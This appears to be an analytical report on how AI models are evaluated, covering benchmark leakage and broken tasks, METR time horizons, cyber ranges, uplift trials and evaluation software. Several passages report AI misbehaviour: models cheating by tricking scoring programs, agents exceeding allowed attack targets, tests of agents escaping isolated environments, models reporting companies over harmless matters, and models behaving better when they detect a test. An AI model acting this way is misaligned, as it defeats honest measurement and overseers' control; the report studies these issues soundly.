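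OpenAI then used another of its models to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task. All three could reproduce the wording or the original fix for some tasks. Given only a task's identification code, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the task's wording and the fix, including line numbers. This is strong evidence that developers had trained the models on some of the answers, but it doesn't show how much this raised the models' scores. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark from Scale AI.

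In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents then investigated these, and a researcher reviewed their findings and judged 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, working in groups of five, judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%.

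SWE-bench Pro thus seems to have had a larger share of unfair tasks than SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark it replaced. Some of SWE-bench Pro's broken tasks have tests that are too lenient, which the February audit was unlikely to find because it covered only tasks that o3 often failed. Excluding these, about 23–25% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken, compared with 16% of SWE-bench Verified's. SWE-bench Pro did have less leakage, since no model could recite a complete fix. Developers who followed OpenAI's advice would therefore have reduced leakage but probably increased the share of unfair tasks.

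The top score of 80.3% amounts to 587 passes. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks were sound, so at least 105 of those passes came from broken tasks. By the engineers' count, lenient tests could account for about 69 of them. In the rest, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the answer.

OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank, so it has an interest in which ones people trust. But it criticised a benchmark it had created, and published examples that other programmers can check. The research organisation Epoch AI also now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch AI runs only the 484 tasks that work on its computers, and substantially upgraded its harness in February 2026, so its older and newer results may not be comparable.

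### A hard mathematics test that lasted 14 months

Epoch AI also runs FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. In July 2025 it added Tier 4, which had 50 research-level problems. The best model solved about 5% of them.

In June 2026 Epoch AI published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a corrected version with 43 problems. The update addressed errors in 42% of the problems across all of FrontierMath's tiers. The technology site QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the new version that September. The model then solved the only problem no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

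The two scores come from different versions of the test, so they are not strictly comparable. Corrections can raise a score, because a model can't get credit for a right answer when the official answer is wrong, but corrections can't plausibly explain a rise from 5% to nearly 100%. A better reason for caution is that OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and had access to many of its problems, as Epoch AI disclosed in 2025.

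Very hard tests may be especially prone to undetected errors, because few people can check the answers. If every model fails a question, the results don't show whether it is difficult or its official answer is wrong. A wrong answer may become visible only when several strong models agree on a different one, and by then the test may be close to saturation. OpenAI said in its July audit that better models have made faults in benchmarks easier to find.

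### What gets a benchmark adopted

GLUE appeared in 2018, when researchers were starting to build models that could handle many language tasks and needed a way to show it. The developers of GPT and BERT, two early and influential language models, both used it to demonstrate their models. Raji and colleagues describe how GLUE came to be accepted as a general marker of progress. SWE-bench also appeared early. The best model could solve only 2% of its tasks at launch, so it was ready when developers began to build programming agents.

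Convenience also helps a benchmark get adopted. GLUE's website accepted answers from any kind of system, and SuperGLUE came with software for running and training models on its tasks. Endorsement by a large company can also help. OpenAI reviewed SWE-bench and selected 500 of its tasks, which gave others a reason to prefer that subset. OpenAI also used the subset itself, which made rivals' scores easier to compare.

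Developers usually launch a model with a table comparing its benchmark scores with those of competitors. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) says that benchmarks now play a central part in marketing new models. It cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on the reasoning test ARC-AGI. Once a benchmark appears in several of these tables, a developer that omits it may seem to have something to hide.

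Akhtar and colleagues read 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025 and found results on 190 benchmarks. With so many to choose from, a company can emphasise the benchmarks on which its model does best.

*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested some of these explanations on 31 safety benchmarks published between November 2022 and November 2024. Twelve covered jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Thirteen covered hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, and six covered prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. The study also collected 382 other papers on the same topics for comparison.

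The study measured adoption mainly by citations per day since release. Software checked each benchmark's code for programming style and errors, and two doctoral researchers tried to run the code, with a limit of four hours per benchmark.

Only 39% of the benchmarks had code that ran without changes. The most common problems were incompatible versions of other software and references to files that didn't exist. Different teams may fix these problems in different ways, so two papers can report results on the same benchmark after running different tests.

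A benchmark's adoption was strongly associated with the prominence of its authors. Chu and colleagues measured prominence with the h-index, which is 20 for a researcher who has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each. The highest h-index among a paper's authors correlated at 0.71 with the paper's citations per day, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Benchmarks with code that ran also had significantly more citations than those without accessible code, but none of the measures of coding standards correlated significantly with adoption.

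These results fit the idea that researchers choose convenient tests by well-known people. But prominent authors may also produce better benchmarks, and Chu and colleagues say they can't separate the two explanations. Citations are an imperfect measure of use, since researchers cite benchmarks they never run. More importantly, tidy code doesn't make a test valid, and a benchmark with badly written code might predict a model's behaviour well, so the study can't show whether researchers overlook the most valid tests.

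### Which benchmarks last longest

Benchmark designers have tried to delay saturation by hiding test questions or by requiring written answers instead of multiple choice. Akhtar and colleagues found little evidence that either approach works. Hidden and public benchmarks had similar levels of saturation, as did multiple-choice and open-ended ones.

The result for hidden questions is weak because only four of the benchmarks kept their questions private. The comparison of answer formats is more informative because the two groups contain 28 and 31 benchmarks and are of similar age.

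Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated: 54.5% of those over five years old were, compared with 42.9% of those up to two years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age was among the strongest predictors of saturation when Akhtar and colleagues considered several factors together. The sample may understate the effect of age because it includes only benchmarks with reasonably current leaderboards, and people may stop updating a leaderboard after its benchmark has been saturated and abandoned.

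Larger benchmarks had lower saturation, which Akhtar and colleagues take as a reason to write more questions. Part of this result follows from their saturation index, which gives larger tests a smaller standard error. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 80% on two tests, one with 100 questions and the other with 10,000. The index is 0.67 for the smaller test and 0.02 for the larger one, although the scores are identical. More questions help testers detect small differences, but models may reach near-perfect scores just as soon.

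Benchmarks that experts had written or selected were less saturated than others of a similar age. This finding seems plausible, but FrontierMath's Tier 4 shows that expert involvement doesn't guarantee a benchmark will remain unsaturated for long when models are improving quickly.

### What stays the same

In all nine benchmarks from GLUE to SWE-bench Pro, testers compare a model's output with fixed answers or run it through fixed checks, then combine the results into one headline number. This basic method has stayed the same since 2018, while developers have repeatedly replaced the tasks.

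Scoring stayed automatic while the tasks changed. Systems tested on GLUE sorted sentences into categories, those tested on MMLU chose from four answers, and many questions in Humanity's Last Exam require a short written answer. Programming tests changed more. Each HumanEval problem requires a single function, while an agent working on SWE-bench has to search through a large project. Automatic scoring has thus behaved like a core part in Murmann and Frenken's sense.

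The review by Bean and colleagues suggests this pattern extends well beyond the famous benchmarks. They searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 for those that introduced a language model benchmark. A language model helped with the first screening, and 29 experts then chose and assessed the final 445 papers. When two experts assessed the same paper, they agreed only moderately, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

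Most of the benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, and 41% used nothing else. Only 13% used human ratings, and fewer than 2% relied on them alone. Fewer than 10% had models carry out complete real-world tasks.

New benchmarks also reuse old material. About 43% reused data from existing benchmarks, and 38% drew on human exams or other existing sources. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a US mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its questions therefore use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score on a benchmark that reuses them doesn't show that a model can do the same calculations with larger numbers.

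Sühr and colleagues have a more basic objection to testing language models with human exams, which is that designers of intelligence and personality tests select the questions by studying how people answer them. Answers that are correlated in people may not be correlated in a language model, so the same score can mean something different. Testers can still use an exam to find out which questions a model gets right, but they need further evidence before they treat the score as a measure of intelligence.

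### Whether rapid replacement prevents lock-in

Language model developers show little sign of being locked in to particular benchmark tasks. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified 18 months after releasing it, although by then developers routinely reported scores on it when they launched models and had a long record of results. That record had become much less useful as scores neared the maximum.

A benchmark's format is harder to replace than its tasks, because users keep many of their tools and skills when they move to new tasks. SuperGLUE's users already knew how GLUE's leaderboard worked. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of SWE-bench, and SWE-bench Pro, like SWE-bench, takes its tasks from the history of software projects.

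Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in how quickly multiple-choice and open-ended benchmarks saturate, so saturation also gives testers little reason to prefer one format to the other. Their comparison doesn't cover human uplift trials or other formats without a leaderboard, so it can't show whether those would take longer to saturate.

Replacing benchmarks quickly may make it harder to learn which format is best. BLEU lasted long enough for researchers to compare it with human ratings every year and gather strong evidence against it. A study of whether scores on a programming benchmark predict useful work might take a year to design, run and publish, but OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro about ten months after the benchmark launched. Researchers could still learn something about the format by studying several benchmarks in succession, but only if they collected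 the same evidence about real work each time.

Benchmark turnover can help a new format gain adoption when the old one can't represent the tasks people now care about, as in the move from HumanEval to SWE-bench. Testers have since tried formats that differ more, such as the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3 and METR's measure of the length of tasks a model can complete. A saturated benchmark leaves room in the results tables published at model launches, and a new kind of test can fill it as easily as a harder version of the old one.

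By Liebowitz and Margolis's standard, the continued use of automatic scoring would be harmful lock-in only if a better method were known, feasible and worth its cost. OpenAI's audits show that automatic scoring can reject a correct repair because it uses an unexpected name, whereas a human reviewer could have accepted it. In its February audit, the company pointed to its own GDPval benchmark as an alternative, in which experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results.

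OpenAI acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources. Human graders also disagree with each other, and a developer that wants to test a new version of its model every day can't wait for them. Automatic scoring may therefore be the best choice for routine development, even if it is a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model. There is strong evidence that the field keeps returning to the same basic method, but nobody has shown that the field would be better off without it.

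Some proposals would change only part of the method. Wohnig and colleagues want testers to keep questions secret, replace a fixed share of them in every round, and publish separate scores for skills such as mathematics and programming. Regular replacement would make saturation and leaks less of a problem, and separate scores would reduce reliance on one overall score. Neither change would prevent correct answers from being marked wrong when the test's author had not foreseen them.

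## Rival ways of testing agents and dangerous capabilities

A developer can tolerate a few wrongly marked answers in a daily programming test, but mistakes matter more when a government wants to know whether a model could break into a company's network or help a novice make a biological weapon. Evaluators have tried several formats for such questions. The best known, with the strongest claim to be a dominant method, is the time horizon, published by METR, a Californian non-profit.

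### Six groups of evaluators

In *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) collected more than 125 papers and recorded 11 features of each, including what it measured, where its tasks came from, who ran the test and why. They then measured the distance between each pair of papers as the proportion of their recorded values that the two did not share. For example, two papers with ten values each, eight of them shared, have 12 distinct values in total, so the distance is 1 − 8/12, or 0.33. The papers formed clusters on a map of these distances, and the clusters broadly matched six paradigms, or shared ways of working.

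| Paradigm | Typical question | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Which system scores highest on the same tasks? | 72 (57%) |
| Exploratory | Does a hunch about how the system behaves hold up? | 18 (14%) |
| Construct-oriented | How much of an underlying ability does the system have? | 15 (12%) |
| Evals | What harm can testers get the system to do? | 13 (10%) |
| Test, evaluation, verification and validation | Does the system stay within guaranteed limits? | 10 (8%) |
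| Real-world impact | What changes when people use the system? | 4 (3%) |

At most six papers belong to more than one paradigm, since the percentages imply a sample of 126 papers and the counts add up to 132. Burden and colleagues say that developers of leading models often combine benchmarks with evals, but that other combinations are uncommon. The groups also use the same words differently. A regulator uses "capability evaluation" to mean a test that helps decide whether a system is safe to release, while a company thinking of buying the system means a test of whether it can do a particular job.

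Benchmarking's 57% doesn't make it a dominant method by Anderson and Tushman's standard. Burden and colleagues deliberately looked for papers that differed from each other, so their counts don't measure how often people use each approach. Their map is also weaker evidence of isolation than it looks, because they drew it using the same recorded features that they used to tell the paradigms apart. Papers with different methods may still cite each other, so counting citations would test the claim more directly.

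### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed expressing a model's ability in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* explains that this scale can measure both old and new models, whereas a single benchmark is usually too hard for the old ones or too easy for the new ones.

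METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR first pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. Anyone who gives up doesn't affect the figure. METR then runs the model six times on each task and checks the results for cheating. Finally, it fits a logistic curve to the results.

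Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)^k)

Here t is the human time for the task, H is the 50% horizon and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If H is two hours and k is 1, the model completes 80% of 30-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an announcement of the original work, reported that the time a task took people strongly predicted whether models would succeed at it. Models then completed almost all tasks that took people under four minutes and fewer than 10% of those that took over about four hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of the paper, reported that the length of tasks that models could complete had doubled roughly every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

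### Who relies on it

The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes AI companies competing for the longest time horizon on METR's chart and investors studying the chart for signs of a slowdown. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a large review of research on AI risks. Forecasters use it too. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, as calling it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

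Other researchers have applied the format to their own tasks, which is better evidence that the method is dominant than the popularity of one chart. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures the length of tasks a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Its estimate for GPT-6 Astra is between eight minutes and an hour, in line with the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 30 minutes for mathematics alone.

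However, many more people read METR's time-horizon chart than measure time horizons themselves. A full evaluation usually takes METR at least one to two weeks, so a laboratory that wants to compare two versions of a model overnight needs a faster method. In the summer of 2026, METR's page still had no figure for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

### Why the longest horizons are uncertain

To find the point at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In ChinaTalk's *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained*, research engineer Florian Brand explains that METR's suite is fairly old and contains few really hard tasks, so the error bars become enormous once models can solve those few.

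In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The model's reading of roughly 16 hours is at the edge of what the test can measure, so it is closer to a minimum than an estimate. It shows that the model is very capable, but not whether progress has sped up. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes how people on social media nevertheless took the reading as a sign that AI was taking off.

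Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that succeeding half the time does not measure reliability, and that the suite has plenty of room left to measure progress if testers require 80% or 95% success. He is right on the second point. In the example above, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of four hours, where METR has more tasks. If horizons double every four months, switching to 80% would extend the suite's useful life by about eight months. Going much higher is difficult, because METR says a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the result.

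A model's horizon also depends on how evaluators score runs in which it cheats. In June 2026, METR posted three incompatible horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored such runs, and said the figures were not robust. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take people 12 hours. It completes three honestly, fails four, and in the other three tricks the scoring program into accepting work it hasn't done. With k fixed at 1, the horizon is 12 × successes ÷ failures, which gives about 5 hours if cheating counts as failure, 9 hours if those runs are excluded, and 18 hours if cheating counts as success.

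| How the tester treats the three cheating runs | Successes and failures | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 3 and 7 | 5 hours |
| Leaves them out | 3 and 4 | 9 hours |
| As successes | 6 and 4 | 18 hours |

Counting faked work as failure seems natural, because a customer gains nothing from it. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as failure could hide a dangerous capability.

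Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions METR's time-horizon scale. He reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. He found that difficulty hardly rose between about two and 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This flat stretch may explain part of the exponential curve in METR's chart.

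Changes to the suite also matter. In January 2026 METR added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons* calculates from the new version that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. Any measuring instrument needs such corrections, and METR published them. But a government that had written "an eight-hour horizon" into a rule in 2025 would have had to decide which version of the scale it meant.

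### Whether an hour of testing equals an hour of work

Like the tasks in SWE-bench, METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them. Witkin lists other ways they differ from real jobs, most of which METR had already pointed out. The model rarely has to work with others, use a limited resource carefully or avoid mistakes it can't undo. He also thinks the people who were timed on the tasks, to provide a human comparison, were too few and too close to METR's own circle.

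OpenAI has measured how often agents succeed at its researchers' own work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the estimated share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed by themselves rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that METR's chart, and forecasts based on it, greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice and that the gap is widening.

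Naam is right that the levels differ. OpenAI's figures imply a 50% horizon of two or three hours in October, far below the 16 hours measured on METR's tasks for Mythos Preview months earlier. Some of this gap may come from different ways of measuring task length. METR times people who are new to a project, and it warns that its figures probably overestimate how long the work would take someone who knows the project well. If a repair takes an insider three hours and a newcomer eight, the same model could have a three-hour horizon on one scale and an eight-hour horizon on the other.

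The evidence that the gap is widening is less clear. If a typical task in OpenAI's two-to-four-hour group takes three hours and k is again 1, the horizon rose from 54 minutes in March to about two and a half hours in October. That is a doubling every four and a half months, close to METR's recent trend. Naam's comparison uses an 80% success threshold and starts in June, which may explain why the results differ.

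Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that current measures can't settle this kind of dispute. To say that progress is speeding up, we need a scale on which each step is the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature. In his view, no measure of AI capability, including benchmark scores, has this property. Fithian's flat stretch is an example of this problem.

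### METR's newer formats

METR published an update on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's evidence on abilities that could speed up AI research, and they state in the rest of the title that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* and reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

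The models looked less capable on the open-ended tasks. In one, they designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful, although the best recent models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Both tests depend on human judgement, so METR has given up some of the automatic scoring that made its original measure easy to repeat.

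METR has also proposed a measure in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent about 16 hours on each 1% gain in speed, which comes to roughly $2,500. Six models each had up to $10,000 to spend, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Unlike a pass mark, this measure captures the size of an improvement, but it works only where people have recorded what their own improvements cost.

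METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 to study AI's effect on research. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German repost of METR's report, says they could interview Anthropic staff and see internal data on training and computing power. Anthropic then redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. With this kind of access, evaluators can answer questions that no outside test could, but nobody else can repeat their study.

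### Two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so a player must work out the rules by trial and error. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the information available to the model during a long game.

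The foundation treats 62.7% as the ARC-AGI-3 score for comparing models, which leaves plenty of room to measure progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents the model as having saturated the benchmark. Whether a benchmark appears saturated can therefore depend on the harness used to test the model.

The two sides disagree about whether the harness features should count as part of the model being tested. If the ability that the games test includes keeping track of past moves, OpenAI's features supply some of that ability. But if the product includes such features, a test without them measures a system that no customer uses. A tester looking for dangerous capabilities has good reason to take the higher score seriously, since an attacker would choose the best harness available. The foundation published both scores and named both harnesses, so readers can pick the relevant score, but the field had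 not agreed beforehand which one to treat as the result.

### Simulated networks

An attack range is a simulated computer network that testers build for a model to break into. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) tested models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company. With a limit of 10 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, released about 18 months later, completed 9.8. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts.

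A cyber range, or simulated network, can test whether a model can use a password it found an hour earlier to reach a machine it has since discovered, which separate hacking puzzles can't. Counting the steps a model completes also shows progress long before any model finishes the whole range. But the count depends on the token budget, and raising it to 100 million tokens improved results by as much as 59%. The institute's ranges also had no defenders watching for intruders, so a model could complete all 32 steps while setting off alarms that would get it removed from a real network at the start.

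### Uplift trials

For biological weapons, evaluators often care more about what a person could do with a model's help than what the model could do alone. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone for a series of virology tasks in a real laboratory.

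Of the people with AI, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without AI. None of these differences was statistically significant.

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most novices into competent virologists, which no set of biology questions could establish. It is weak evidence against a smaller effect. The completion rates correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. By the usual calculation, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. This one already took a summer of supervised laboratory work, and leading developers had released newer models by the time the results appeared.

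Researchers don't yet agree on what "uplift" means. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that the research organisation RAND uses the word for any gain in human performance from AI, while the UK institute uses it for help to people who want to cause harm. OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one model version to the next. The paper proposes 33 guidelines for randomised controlled trials in AI evaluation, and NIST has also published a draft on such trials.

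Several of the guidelines deal with problems that drug trials rarely face, such as the model changing halfway through or people in the comparison group secretly using AI. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 20% to 40%, but 30% of the comparison group use it anyway. That group will succeed 26% of the time, and the measured gain will be 14 percentage points instead of 20.

The guidelines also recommend stronger statistical evidence before anyone claims a new effect, with a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. To detect a rise from 20% to 40%, a trial would then need about 133 people in each group instead of 79. This would prevent some false alarms, but it would add time and expense to what is already the slowest and most expensive format. That may be a bad tradeoff for a government trying to catch a danger early.

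### Open-world evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue for a much less formal approach in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. In their first experiment, they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent had to deal with accounts, forms and Apple's review process, which benchmarks normally leave out because they are hard to reproduce or score automatically. The agent succeeded, with one avoidable human intervention.

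A single success is nearly useless for estimating an agent's reliability, because an agent that succeeds in its only attempt could have a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 100%. But one success is enough to show that AI can do something, such as publish an app or break into a bank. Researchers can also read the full record to find out where the agent struggled, where a person helped, and whether it took a shortcut that an automatic score would have rewarded. Comparing models this way is hard because Apple, for example, may treat the next app differently.

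### Automated audits

Automated audits are designed to find out what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to misbehave, which is not the main purpose of the formats above. One language model plays the people and tools around the model under test, and another grades the transcripts. Anthropic's open-source tool Petri (2025) works this way. Anthropic's researchers wrote 111 starting scenarios and tried them on 14 models, looking for behaviour such as deceiving users. They found that some models would report a company for wrongdoing even when the supposed offence was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets.

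An audit run by AI models can cover thousands of conversations, more than any team of people would have time to hold, but it is limited by those models' weaknesses. The grader may miss a subtle deception, and the model under test may detect that the scenario is artificial and behave better than usual.

Developers have also built narrower tests of what models tend to do. In *AI #196*, Zvi mentions Anthropic's Siren, which tempts agents to escape from 26 isolated computing environments. OpenAI built a test after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 during an evaluation of their hacking skills. The test gives a model a very hard or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond the target it is allowed to attack. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

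That is a large improvement on this test, but OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about, so the result is weaker evidence about failures it hasn't thought of. Even a model that never misbehaves in 100 independent trials could have a true failure rate as high as 3%, and a company that runs millions of agents would see many failures at that rate.

### Whether one format is winning

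The main evidence for convergence comes from agent tasks with automatic scoring. In METR's suite, the attack ranges and ARC-AGI-3, a system uses tools or makes moves over many steps, and software checks the outcome. Several groups now express results as time horizons, and this measure looks like the early front runner, in Suárez's terms.

But evaluators are still inventing formats, so the field doesn't yet show the first of the four signs of convergence, a fall in the number of new formats. METR itself has added tests that need human graders, a measure in dollars and a study from inside a company. It would have had little reason to add these if its original measure were enough. Sayash Kapoor, who advocates open-world evaluations, welcomed the more creative tasks in METR's November update.

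Much of the recent work looks like refinement. Fithian's reanalysis and the guidelines for uplift trials each improve a different existing format, so they bring the field closer to having several mature methods than to having one.

### Whether to expect a winner at all

Burden and colleagues argue that each paradigm serves a different need. The maker of a self-driving car wants guarantees about the worst case, while the developer of a pet photo-sorting app may be content with a good average score on a benchmark. If they are right, the field will continue to need several paradigms rather than settle on one.

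The argument is strongest where two questions are logically separate. A perfect measure of a model's hacking skill wouldn't show whether the model would ever hack anyone unprompted, so tests of ability can't replace tests of tendencies. Similarly, testing a model on its own can't show what a novice would manage to do with it.

The case for using several test formats is weaker where the results of one might predict the results of another. Doctors often rely on a cheap blood test because earlier trials showed that it predicts who will fall ill. Similarly, if biology benchmarks reliably predicted the results of uplift trials, evaluators could use the benchmarks routinely and run a trial only occasionally, as a check, although the two formats would still serve different purposes.

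Researchers have run too few uplift trials to know whether benchmark scores can predict uplift. One discouraging result comes from the trial by Hong and colleagues, where models that had done well on biology questions produced no clear gain for novices. Finding out would take perhaps a dozen trials of different models, along with benchmark scores for each model. By the time researchers finished them, the leading models might be too different for the results to apply.

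Some of the current variation among tests also has nothing to do with their purpose. RAND and OpenAI don't need different definitions of "uplift", and METR and OpenAI could agree on whether to measure an hour of work by an insider's pace or a newcomer's. Evaluators could agree on such definitions even if they disagree about which tests to run, and their results would then be easier to compare.

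## What has been standardised so far

By late 2026, evaluators had agreed most on tests that a computer can score. They shared software for running these tests and formats for recording the results, and governments had published guidance on how to conduct them. Official US guidance on uplift trials was only a draft from November 2026, and developers still chose their own pass marks.

### Shared software

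EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, maintains a free software package called the Language Model Evaluation Harness. It contains ready-made versions of many benchmarks, each with a fixed prompt and scoring rule. From 2023 to 2025, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, used the package to rank thousands of models on its Open LLM Leaderboard. Developers who wanted a place on the leaderboard had to accept the package's prompts and scoring.

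Stanford's HELM also fixes which tasks to run. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Percy Liang and colleagues wrote that the average model had previously been tested on only 17.9% of HELM's core tasks. They raised this to 96% by testing 30 models themselves. Besides accuracy, they measured other things, such as how often the models produced toxic text.

Two evaluation packages can give the same model very different scores on the same benchmark. In 2023 Hugging Face investigated why Meta's LLaMA 65B model had a much lower MMLU score on its leaderboard than in Meta's paper. It compared three programs that ran the same questions but picked out the model's answer in different ways.

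| Program | What counts as the model's answer | LLaMA 65B | Falcon 40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MMLU code | The likeliest of the letters A to D | 63.6% | 55.8% |
| HELM | The likeliest next piece of text, whatever it is | 63.7% | 57.1% |
| EleutherAI's package | The likeliest of the four full answers | 48.8% | 52.7% |

Falcon scored higher than LLaMA on MMLU in EleutherAI's package, but lower in the other two implementations. EleutherAI later changed its code to match the original implementation. Until then, the leaderboard had used EleutherAI's earlier scoring method for thousands of models, although nobody had agreed that it was the right one.

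The UK AI Security Institute released a more flexible package, Inspect, in 2024. A tester supplies the tasks, the procedure the model follows and the scoring rule, and can change each separately. Inspect can therefore run multiple-choice questions, open questions graded by a language model, and agent tasks inside an isolated computer. METR and Epoch AI both use it, and Anthropic built its audit tool Petri on it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the guide the tax office followed, names Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot as suitable packages.

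Two teams that both use Inspect can still give a model different tools or a different number of attempts, so their scores may not be comparable. However, their logs will have the same format, which makes it easier to find out why the scores differ.

### What testers disclose

McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM in 2025, after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, charities and AI companies. It sets out what a developer should disclose about its chemical and biological tests when it releases a model. This includes which threat each test relates to, how the developer scored the answers, how hard it tried to draw out the model's abilities, and how people did on the same test. STREAM is voluntary and leaves the choice of test to the developer.

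Every Eval Ever is a common data format for evaluation results, with a public collection of results that use it. A record can include the model, the settings and whether the developer or an outsider ran the test. Converters turn the output of EleutherAI's package, HELM and Inspect into this format, so testers can keep the software they already use. Conversion doesn't change the scores, so a record of LLaMA's 48.8% would only help a reader see why it differs from 63.7%.

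In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) combined these records with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. They collected 730 recommendations from 52 papers to decide what a good record should contain. They also replaced the usual bare claim, such as "GPT-5 scores 99.4% on MATH", with a path that shows where the number came from. Here, the figure is accuracy on the advanced questions in a version of MATH called MATH-500, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis.

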